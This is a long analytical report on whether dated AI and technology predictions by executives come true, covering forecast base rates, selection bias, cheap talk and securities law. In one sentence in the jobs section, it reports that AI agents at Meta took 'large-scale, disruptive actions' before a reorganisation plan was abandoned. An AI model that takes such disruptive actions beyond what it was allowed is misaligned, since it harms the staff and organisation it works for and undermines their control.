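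"Intern" can mean many things, and OpenAI both chose the definition and judged whether it had been met. The definition doesn't require a system to learn a project over several months, notice when an instruction makes no sense or need less help by the end, as a human intern does.

The announcement is still believable on that definition, because a competitor had already described something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But OpenAI's definition requires only that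 a system carry out a well-defined task under human direction.

### Predictions that were too cautious

OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too cautious, whereas most of the other forecasts were too optimistic. In late 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

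These discoveries are significant by any reasonable standard. OpenAI had expected them in a little over two years, and they came in about eleven months, a delay factor of about 0.4. The company had the best available view of its own models and still overestimated the time by more than a factor of two. Altman had also predicted, more vaguely, that AI would be capable of "novel scientific discovery" in the second half of the decade, and this happened less than two years into that five-year period.

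Schmidt's forecast on the same subject was much more accurate. In 2025, he said AI would likely produce world-class mathematicians within a year. His deadline therefore fell sometime in 2026, and October was either in time or a few months late. Many listeners in 2025 would have called his forecast hype and considered OpenAI's forecast responsible.

The same proofs changed how some older predictions look. Taylor recorded a 2024 forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A foundation offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Taylor correctly marked the prediction false, but less than a year after its deadline, AI had helped to solve one of the problems.

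Sceptics have also been wrong, by underestimating progress. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded an AI company, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Litt risked three dollars for every dollar he could win, so he must have thought the chance was below 25%. AI has now met the quality standard at least once, though the outcome of the bet may still depend on the cost.

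Taylor was also too cautious. In 2023 she doubted that language models would soon master a kind of word puzzle that people find easy, in which the answer must repeat certain words a set number of times. She later marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated progress, "especially from reasoning models".

At least one sceptic was right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up for a bet. Taylor judged him correct, finding that AI might pass one of them. Marcus's prediction worked well where Krishna's did not because Marcus named the tasks, the number and the date, while Krishna gave a general reason why AI would stay near its current level.

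### Benchmarks, jobs and AGI

Predictions about test results have done best. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's online scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five of the 12 forecasts it tracked and graded only one as correct. That forecast was that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 points in 2025, enough for gold.

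Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic but not one of its leaders, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The usual measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on this measure in early 2026, so Schrittwieser was a few months too cautious. However, an employer would want a success rate well above half, and a 12-hour result on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a model can do any job for 12 hours.

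Like some executives' numerical forecasts, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that independent forecasters published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, first estimated that progress on its measurable claims was at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later at about 75%.

Predictions about jobs have done worse. The Ledger marked as missed both Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce and a 2016 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. In August 2026 the same site's news page, *The Wire* (2026), linked to an investigation of Meta's plan to reorganise around AI, which included cutting some teams by 60%. According to the investigation, agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions" before Meta abandoned the plan.

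These are predictions about deployment. Besides reading scans, a radiologist talks to patients and colleagues and takes responsibility for the diagnosis. AI still seems to have affected employment, despite the failed predictions. *The Wire* also lists a Stanford study that found a 19% shortfall in entry-level employment in the fields most exposed to AI. At Anthropic, the share of junior staff among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. So far AI seems to have mostly affected people trying to get their first job, a group that few of the executives' headline predictions mentioned.

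Predictions about AGI are the hardest to judge because each speaker defines it differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he will consider a machine AGI when it can invent a scientific conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Proving the hypothesis would not be enough. In 2025 he thought such a machine was three to five years away. Others would accept a machine that could do most paid work, even if it produced nothing original.

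Outside judges can also change the test. Taylor called Amodei's 90% prediction "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Counting lines may be a poor way to measure progress, but it's the natural reading of what Amodei said, and judging him by a harder test is as arbitrary as letting OpenAI define what counts as an intern. Taylor didn't need the stricter test to mark him wrong, because Amodei had missed the deadline for most of Anthropic's code.

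The scorecards also track very few predictions. Five predictions, one of them successful, are too few to show much about AI executives in general, especially as the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims and one of its four failures dates from 2016.

### Predictions still open

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months | January 2027 |
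| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, early 2026 | AI automates most white-collar tasks within 18 months | About August 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 |

Anthropic's prediction is the most important and, unlike most predictions of this kind, describes what "powerful AI" would be able to do. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every computer interface a person can, work independently on complex problems for "hours, days, or even weeks", and act on the physical world.

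The first part is arguably true in mathematics, but mathematics is one discipline. On the third part, METR found in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the longest METR's test could measure. Anthropic wrote in June that AI might be able to do tasks lasting days in 2026 and tasks lasting weeks in 2027. If the prediction requires "even weeks", Anthropic's projection suggests it would come true late in the predicted range or after it.

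Anthropic's evidence on its models' scientific judgment is also mixed. The company collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had Mythos Preview suggest a next step for each. A second model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, Anthropic's models did better only about 20% of the time. By September, the company credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). This was substantial progress, though people still led most of the work.

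Amodei gave a longer range at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "two years, three years, maybe four", with 70% or 80% confidence. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so Anthropic's official date falls at or before its start. Anyone who scores the company in 2027 should say which forecast they are using.

Amodei's forecasts about software engineering varied in a similar way. At Davos in January 2026, he suggested that AI might do most or all of the job within six to twelve months. Soon afterwards he told Patel that he expected AI to do "end-to-end coding" in one or two years. The second claim was less tentative but allowed about twice as long, and a newspaper could have quoted either as his forecast.

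Suleyman's prediction covers far more kinds of work than Amodei's and depends on employers' decisions as well as AI's capabilities. Its deadline is about eight months away. He also said in 2025 that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons", a claim nobody could test.

OpenAI has more than a year before its automated researcher is due, and in September it reported "strong progress". The definition of the researcher is less open to interpretation than the intern's was, because the system would have to choose its own research questions. OpenAI has not named an outside judge for the researcher either.

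## How often do dated industry predictions come true, and which ones do we see?

A base rate has to count ordinary predictions as well as the famous ones about cars, reactors and AI. Few such counts exist for company predictions. The best one covers cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells.

### 273 predictions about cultured meat

*Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan's study for the research institute Rethink Priorities, compiles 273 public predictions. Journalists at *Mother Jones* magazine had gathered 186, mostly from cultured meat companies and a few from researchers. Another 11 came from a charity evaluator, and Dullaghan found the remaining 76 while working on a different project. The predictions ranged from a few days to fifty years ahead.

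The first sale of cultured meat took place in December 2020, when a private club in Singapore served chicken nuggets from the American company Eat Just. The nuggets were about 70% cultured meat, and Eat Just sold them at a loss. By January 2022, 90 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market had come due. Ten were right, a hit rate of 11%, and the other 80 were all too early.

Some of the correct predictions were also rather easy to make. In Dullaghan's original 2021 count, nine of the 65 market predictions then due had come true. Three of the nine said only that a product was "at least" some number of years away, so they would have been correct even if the product had never arrived. A fourth was Eat Just's announcement in December 2020 that it would sell nuggets that week. One of the other five counts as correct only if a nugget sold at a loss is "commercially viable". No prediction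 with a horizon longer than seven years came true.

Dullaghan did not search systematically for the predictions in this count and warned that the sample is probably not representative. Many of the predictions are vague, although Dullaghan doubted that reading them differently would change the result by anything like a factor of ten.

The predictions are also far from independent. In February 2018 Eat Just's chief executive, Josh Tetrick, said that the company would introduce a cultured meat product at the end of that year. A year later the company promised a nugget in Asia during 2019. These count as two misses, but the company made the same mistake about the same product both times. Even predictions by different companies mostly depended on the same event, so if somebody had sold a nugget in 2017, many of the 80 misses would have been hits. If the 90 predictions had been independent trials,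 the true hit rate would probably lie between 6% and 19%. Because they were not, the count is much weaker evidence than that range suggests about how predictions by companies in other industries will do.

The pandemic may have caused some misses by closing laboratories and restaurants, but it can't explain Eat Just's missed dates in 2018 and 2019. It's also debatable whether a forecaster should excuse such misses, since large surprises do happen and an estimate of how often companies keep their dates needs to include them. A more practical problem is that the count stops in January 2022. Another 113 market predictions were still open in 2021, and most of them were due by 2026.

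Finally, most of these predictions are about when a product would reach the market. One company, Memphis Meats, was already growing small quantities of beef, pork and chicken in 2016, when its founders expected to have products on the market within five years. It still had to make the meat cheaply and in bulk, and get a regulator's approval. The 11% figure therefore probably understates how well these companies predicted what they could do in a laboratory.

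Product dates slip even when the product is simple and the buyers have already paid. The management researcher Ethan Mollick studied Kickstarter projects in *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (2014). Most founders in design and technology eventually delivered, but more than 75% delivered late, though their deadlines were usually only months away. Projects that raised more money tended to have longer delays, so a lack of funds doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

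### Hit rates for technology forecasts in general

Researchers have checked larger and more varied collections of technology forecasts, but most of the forecasters were government agencies, think tanks and expert panels. None of the studies gives a separate hit rate for executives.

The oldest collection is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

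Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts averaged "Okay" or better and were counted as accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to people's homes were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. This is ambiguous, but the book's second list helps to clarify it. They would have accepted even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, on the 25 "less likely" innovations in that list. The top of that range is 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought each of the first 100 innovations more likely than that. They were right on about 45% of them. Muehlhauser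 called this extreme overconfidence, worse than is typical of untrained people answering general knowledge questions.

#### The thirty per cent rule

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A forecast counted as right if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. This means a delay factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so Sergey Brin's prediction about self-driving cars, with a factor of 1.6, would have failed. Of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead, 38% to 39% were right, compared with only 14% of those looking further ahead.

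That study had 310 checked forecasts. A larger one for the US Department of Defense followed in 2012. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Shorter-range forecasts again did better. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts based on numerical trends were better at predicting when. If executives resemble other experts in this respect, a listener should trust their predictions of what will happen more than their dates.

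*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found almost no difference in accuracy by horizon. It covered 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, taken from 16 documents on subjects from computing to population. The hit rate was 35% overall, 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond twenty. The scoring rule may partly explain why these rates are so similar, because it allows a ten-year forecast to be three years out but a thirty-year forecast to be nine years out. However, long forecasts did worse under the same rule in the study by Fye and colleagues, so the choice of documents must matter as well.

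Mullins's comparison of methods also depends heavily on which documents the forecasts came from. Numerical trend analysis was right 48% of the time and expert opinion only 16%. But all or nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general. The trend forecasts came from three documents, whose hit rates ranged from 20% to 68%.

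Mullins's evidence does not support the report's conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess. In the sample used for the tests, expert opinion scored 17%, below the estimated 21% for a random guess. The statistical test was designed to detect methods that were worse than guessing, and its failure to show that expert opinion was worse is not evidence that it was better.

Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the record of cultured meat. The difference arises largely because an analyst can calculate how many years off a forecast was only if the event has happened. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample had a date of arrival. Many of the rest predicted something that had still not happened, so they include the most overoptimistic forecasts. A similar calculation for fusion would leave out every company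 that has yet to produce electricity.

Some forecasts were too cautious. For the nineteen expert forecasts with a date of arrival, the event came on average about six years before the predicted date. In one of the odder cases, the RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. The analysts suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

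#### Military forecasts for 2020

The highest hit rate comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), a study by two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s works, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts, with partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles. The graders considered 36 of the 38 information forecasts at least half right, but only 30 of the 43 physical ones. Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made a generation earlier.

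The score is high partly because the test was easy to pass. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, had put the system on sale or was using it, even experimentally. The technology didn't have to be widely adopted, and arriving ten years early still counted as a success. Kott and Perconti reasonably chose this test because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and wars as much as on technology. Their figure therefore measures capability, which few of the other studies isolate. However, Kott, Perconti and the graders all worked for the Army and had some interest in showing that long-range forecasting is worth paying for.

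The hit rate for the same 81 forecasts changes considerably with the definition of success. It is 81% if half-right forecasts count as successes, and 89% if a forecast only has to name a direction of research that still looks promising. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, told a NATO audience that the accuracy was "76% or better", depending on the definition.

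### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Forecasts | Number scored | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured meat on the market | 90 | Mostly a few years | On sale by the date | 11% |
| Kickstarter deliveries | Not comparable | Mostly months | Delivered by the promised date | Under 25% |
| Technology, Fye and colleagues | 310 | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
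| Technology, the same study | Part of the 310 | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mixed subjects, Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon, or inside a stated range | 35% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list | 100 | 33 years | Eight judges' average rating | 45% |
| Military technology, Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | A working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

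The simple average of the success rates for cultured meat, Mullins's documents, Kahn and Wiener's list and military technology is 42%. That isn't the success rate of any group of forecasters, because each study defined success differently. For example, if a machine predicted to arrive in ten years arrives in five, the prediction is right by the rule for military technology but wrong by the thirty per cent rule. If the machine arrives in 12 years, the prediction is wrong by the military rule but right by the thirty per cent rule.

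The forecasts also differed in difficulty. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that anyone can build a good record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. The remedy is to compare forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extension of the trend, but hardly any of the old collections included one. Kahn and Wiener's 80% for computing might reflect unusual skill, or it might be what any engineer would have scored in 1967.

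Most of the records also omit the forecasters' stated confidence, so nobody can check their calibration. Many forecasts are never scored. Mullins could not check more than 40% of the forecasts that seemed specific enough to assess. Muehlhauser, whose organisation commissioned that study, concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past exercises of this kind.

That verdict is a little too pessimistic for this report's purpose. Studies covering different decades, with different judges and scoring rules, agree that forecasts about computing and information do better than forecasts about physical machines. Fusion and self-driving cars also fit this pattern. Cultured meat is the closest match for an executive's promise about a new product, because most of the predictions came from companies talking about their own work. But the 11% figure comes from one young industry's predictions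 about one event, so it would be only a rough starting probability elsewhere.

### From private beliefs to public predictions

Each of these counts draws only on public predictions that researchers could find. Several filters determine which insider beliefs reach that record, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

Selection for optimism begins when people choose their careers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view of a technology as partly knowledge and partly other factors, such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to expertise are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. Founding a company selects for optimism even more strongly, since very few people give up a salary to build something they expect to take forty years. This selection would make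 executives' predicted dates early even if they weren't also overconfident, as surveys suggest they are.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the collection of AI predictions discussed earlier, AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts considers that gap a likely upper limit on the selection bias between the two groups. Some of the gap may exist because the other researchers were too pessimistic, but they are the larger group, so selection should have distorted their average less.

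AI Impacts also cautions that expertise could explain the gap. People who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more about it, in which case it would be a mistake to discount their early dates. If the gap is mostly due to selection, AGI researchers' predictions should prove too early as their dates arrive, whereas if it is mostly due to expertise, their predictions should be more accurate than their colleagues'. AI's rapid progress since 2023 favours the earlier dates, so expertise probably explains at least part of the gap, though this progress doesn't show that optimists in other fields are right.

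Optimistic groups skew the average prediction because they make predictions more often than other groups. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. The imbalance is probably worse in public statements, because someone who thinks a technology is impossible, or a century away, has little reason to publish a date for it and is unlikely to be asked for one at a conference.

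#### The earliest of twenty honest estimates

Newspapers then choose among the people who do speak. To see how much this can matter, suppose twenty people are equally well informed about a machine that will first work at the start of 2036. At the start of 2026, each honestly estimates that date. Their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of four years. The average of the twenty estimates will be close to 2036.

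But a reporter may quote only the earliest. Among twenty draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean:

expected error of the earliest estimate = 1.87 × 4 ≈ 7.5 years too early

On average, the reporter will therefore tell readers that the machine is due in the middle of 2028. They will expect to wait two and a half years but will have to wait ten, a delay factor of 4, even though nobody exaggerated or was biased. The chance that the earliest of the twenty estimates is no more than one year early is about one in 28,000.

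The error grows slowly with the size of the crowd. On average, the earliest of five estimates is about 4.7 years too early, and the earliest of a hundred is about ten years too early. The error shrinks if people share information. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all make, the part that differs between them has a standard deviation of only 2.8 years, and the earliest estimate is about 5.3 years earlier than the group's average. Neither averaging the estimates nor choosing a different speaker removes the shared mistake.

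A reader who knew that the quoted person had given the earliest of twenty dates could add seven and a half years, but readers seldom know how many other people the reporter could have quoted. A reporter who wants a sceptic and picks the latest of the twenty dates will publish an estimate that is on average seven and a half years too late.

#### What happens to the predictions afterwards

Searching an archive years later can make an industry look more reliable than it was, because predictions that have been taken offline are harder to find than those a company is proud of and keeps repeating. When a company fails, its website disappears and its former executives have no reason to bring up its old predictions. A surviving company may also delete predictions, sometimes before the predicted date, as Helion did when it removed from its website the prediction that its first power plant would begin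 producing electricity by 2028.

Critics' collections have the opposite fault, because people who set out to compile failed predictions leave out the successes, however many there were. Muehlhauser notes that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few prescient examples, while those who think it doesn't tend to list a few bad ones.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the AI industry, has published predictions for the following year since 2018 and graded them afterwards. Its page *The Calls We Got Right* describes 11 of its best predictions, ten graded correct and one partly correct. The same page reports that of all 69 graded forecasts, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Separate lists of the hits and the misses would both be accurate but would make the same forecaster look very different.

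The strict hit rate for the whole record is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial successes. This rate is more useful than either list, even though the forecasters graded themselves and were sometimes generous. For instance, they predicted that more than $100 million would go to organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They counted this as correct because Anthropic raised $450 million, but Anthropic also spends money building and selling AI models.

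### How to draw a fair sample

A researcher who wants a fair sample has to choose the sources before knowing what they contain. For example, the researcher could use the quarterly earnings calls, where executives answer investors' questions, from every carmaker and car-technology company in a stock index between 2012 and 2022. The researcher should use the 2012 version of the index so that companies that later collapsed stay in the sample. Readers of the transcripts would then extract every claim that a technology will be able to do something by a stated date, whether or not anyone quoted it.

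Whoever writes the resolution criteria should not know how the predictions turned out, since a judge who knows the outcome can always find a reading of the prediction that fits it. The criteria should separate capability from product dates and widespread use. Unfulfilled predictions should stay in the data, with the delay so far recorded as a lower bound. Predictions too vague to check should at least be counted in the total, because otherwise an executive who is vague whenever the outlook is poor would get an excellent score.

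If an executive gives the same date on four calls, that should count as one prediction for most purposes. To estimate a hit rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a researcher needs nearly 290 independent predictions (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288). Claims that depend on the same breakthrough are not independent, so covering several technologies would be better than collecting thousands of statements about one.

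Earnings calls have their own biases. Executives usually speak more carefully to shareholders than on podcasts, and companies that have never sold shares to the public, including most fusion companies, don't hold such calls. A second sample could cover these companies by taking every press release from a fixed list of them, using copies archived at the time. This work is tedious, which may be why so little of it exists. Experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked checking existing forecasts, including those only partly resolved, among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting.

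## Why do executives' predictions tend to run early?

When reporters quote the boldest of many honest estimates, the dates they print will be too early. That doesn't explain why the same person keeps missing in the same direction, as Musk did with self-driving cars. Such executives either know that a later date is more likely and have reasons not to say so, or they believe their predictions. If they are exaggerating, a better estimate exists inside the company, and the size of the exaggeration should change with their incentives. If they believe their predictions, there may be no better estimate to find.

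### How much a listener can believe

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker suffers no penalty when it proves false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk between a well-informed speaker and a listener who will act on the information. The speaker can tell the whole truth and be believed if the two want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed, an outcome that MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes call babbling. Between these extremes, the speaker can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, and the range gets wider as their interests diverge.

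Suppose a laundry-folding robot will first work sometime in the next ten years, and an investor considers every date in that period equally likely. The chief executive knows the date and wants the investor to expect the robot a year early. If the investor believed exact dates, the chief executive would always subtract a year, so the investor can't believe them. If both sides measure their losses by squared error, the chief executive can credibly send at most two different messages, "within seven years" and "later than that".

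An investor who hears the first message expects the robot in 3.5 years on average, and one who hears the second expects it in 8.5. A chief executive who knows that the robot will take seven years would like the investor to expect six. Six is 2.5 years from both estimates, so the chief executive gains nothing by choosing the wrong message. If the chief executive wanted to make the estimate only half a year earlier, three messages would be believable: under 5.3 years, 5.3 to 8.7 years, and longer. The earliest range is the widest because a speaker who exaggerates would most like to say "soon". If the chief executive wanted to make the estimate 2.5 or more years earlier, the investor would learn nothing from any message.

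Executives name exact years partly because some of their listeners can be fooled. But exaggeration can persist even when it fools nobody. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) describes a model by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia in which investors correct perfectly for a manager's bias and the manager still has to exaggerate. For example, if investors add two years to every date they hear, they will take 2030 to mean 2032, so an executive who expects 2030 has to say 2028. Investors who know the convention aren't misled, but a newspaper reader who takes 2028 literally will expect the capability two years too early.

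### What an early date can buy

A start-up with nothing to sell has to persuade investors and engineers that it will produce something before its money runs out, and an early date helps with both. It may also lead customers to wait instead of buying a rival's product. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, analyse how a company may announce a product it doesn't intend to develop so that competitors won't develop one either. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied software announcements and concluded that some firms deliberately used vaporware, the industry's name for products announced long before they exist, to discourage rivals.

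Customers who wait for a new product can also hurt the company that announced it, because they stop buying its current one. *Vaporware: a tug of war between market freezing and cannibalisation* finds that vaporware is profitable only for a firm with a small enough market share and a new product that improves enough on the old one. A fusion start-up fits that description well, since it has no current sales to lose. Reputation also restrains firms. In Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's *Vaporware* (2010), announcements are cheap talk but still convey some information because the firm cares whether people will believe the next one.

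*Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, while investors ignored those that a company could easily take back. But investors are much worse at judging how the product will do. *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (Michigan State University, 2017) reports that their reactions to the announcements of 208 vehicles between 2001 and 2014 correctly predicted later performance only 48% to 55% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. A rise in a company's share price after an executive names a date is therefore weak evidence that the date is right.

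### Earnings forecasts

Managers' forecasts of their own companies' profits are better than technology predictions for testing whether executives bias forecasts strategically, because there are many of them and an audited report soon shows whether each was right. Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share that 600 firms issued between 1996 and 2000, on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. They also estimated how hard each firm's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts, because outsiders have trouble spotting a dishonest forecast when honest ones often miss.

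Where earnings were hard to predict, managers of financially distressed firms made more optimistic forecasts than managers of healthy ones. This alone doesn't prove that they biased their forecasts deliberately, because desperate managers might sincerely hope for too much, especially when the future is unclear. Managers in industries dominated by a few firms made more pessimistic forecasts than others, presumably to deter new competitors, whom high profits would attract. This pessimism is harder to explain as wishful thinking than the distressed managers' optimism.

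*Financial Distress and the Credibility of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2003) suggests that managers have less reason to fear the penalties for a bad forecast when their firm or job may not last long enough for them to face those penalties. A founder who has one year of funding left and predicts a machine in five years is in much the same position.

Investors at first adjusted for only part of the bias. When a forecast was higher than analysts expected, the share price responded less if Rogers and Stocken's model predicted that the manager was being optimistic, and the adjustment seemed complete. When a forecast was lower than expected, investors initially took it at face value, though it was no less biased, and corrected their mistake only later. People who discount executives' optimistic dates may similarly fail to question pessimistic ones.

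HKUST (2016) describes research finding that managers who made consistent errors had more influence on share prices and analysts' forecasts, because investors can correct for a steady bias.

These results probably understate how much executives exaggerate about technology. No auditor checks whether a robot folds laundry as well as an adult, and a prediction's deadline may be years away rather than months. Rogers and Stocken found more bias where it was harder to detect, but nobody seems to have run the same test on dated capability predictions.

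### What American law allows

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that protects companies and executives from some lawsuits over failed forecasts. Under § 78u–5 of the U.S. Code, investors cannot win damages if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. An executive making a forecast aloud can refer listeners to a written document for the detailed warnings, and the section imposes no duty to update an outdated forecast. Opponents of the law said it would give firms a "license to lie", according to Knowledge at Wharton.

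The protection applies only in private lawsuits and only to companies that file regular reports with the securities regulator. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), other companies can use an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which also depends on adequate warnings. Courts separately dismiss claims about puffery, or boasting too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

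Tesla has benefited from these rules. In 2017 it said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it missed the target. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later held that the safe harbour applied because the goal was "unquestionably" forward-looking and Tesla had given ample warnings, Teslarati reported.

Investors also sued over what Tesla and Musk said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A district judge dismissed the case in 2024, calling many of Musk's claims "corporate puffery" and others forward-looking (Hawkins, 2024). The investors could have amended their complaint (Stempel, 2024), but they appealed instead, arguing that Musk had a clear motive to deceive them because he needed a higher share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*).

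The investors lost their appeal in December 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), an unpublished ruling that sets no precedent. *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal* quotes the court's reasons. The court held that some of Musk's statements about timing were opinions, which investors could not sue over, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that the rest were false when he made them. Tesla's more modest letters to California's regulator did not help the investors, because Tesla confirmed to the regulator that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and never said the timeline was impossible. The judges then refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

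Two other disputes continued into 2026. In April Tesla asked a court to dismiss another proposed investor class action, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). Car buyers have got further than investors by suing under Californian consumer law, where the safe harbour in federal securities law doesn't apply. A judge let them proceed as a class, then paused the case in January while Tesla appealed that decision (Mealey's, 2026, *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*). In March Tesla argued that the plaintiff had not shown the buyers saw the disputed self-driving claims (Mealey's, 2026, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim*).

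The investors' defeat doesn't show that Musk's dates were reasonable, or even that he believed them, because the courts ruled on the investors' allegations before any trial of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in July 2026 in a case about the solar company SunPower. Alston & Bird's *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026) concludes from that case that investors can't rely on hindsight and must show what the speaker knew at the time. Unfortunately, this may make an executive who never asks the engineers for a realistic date legally safer than one who asks and ignores the answer.

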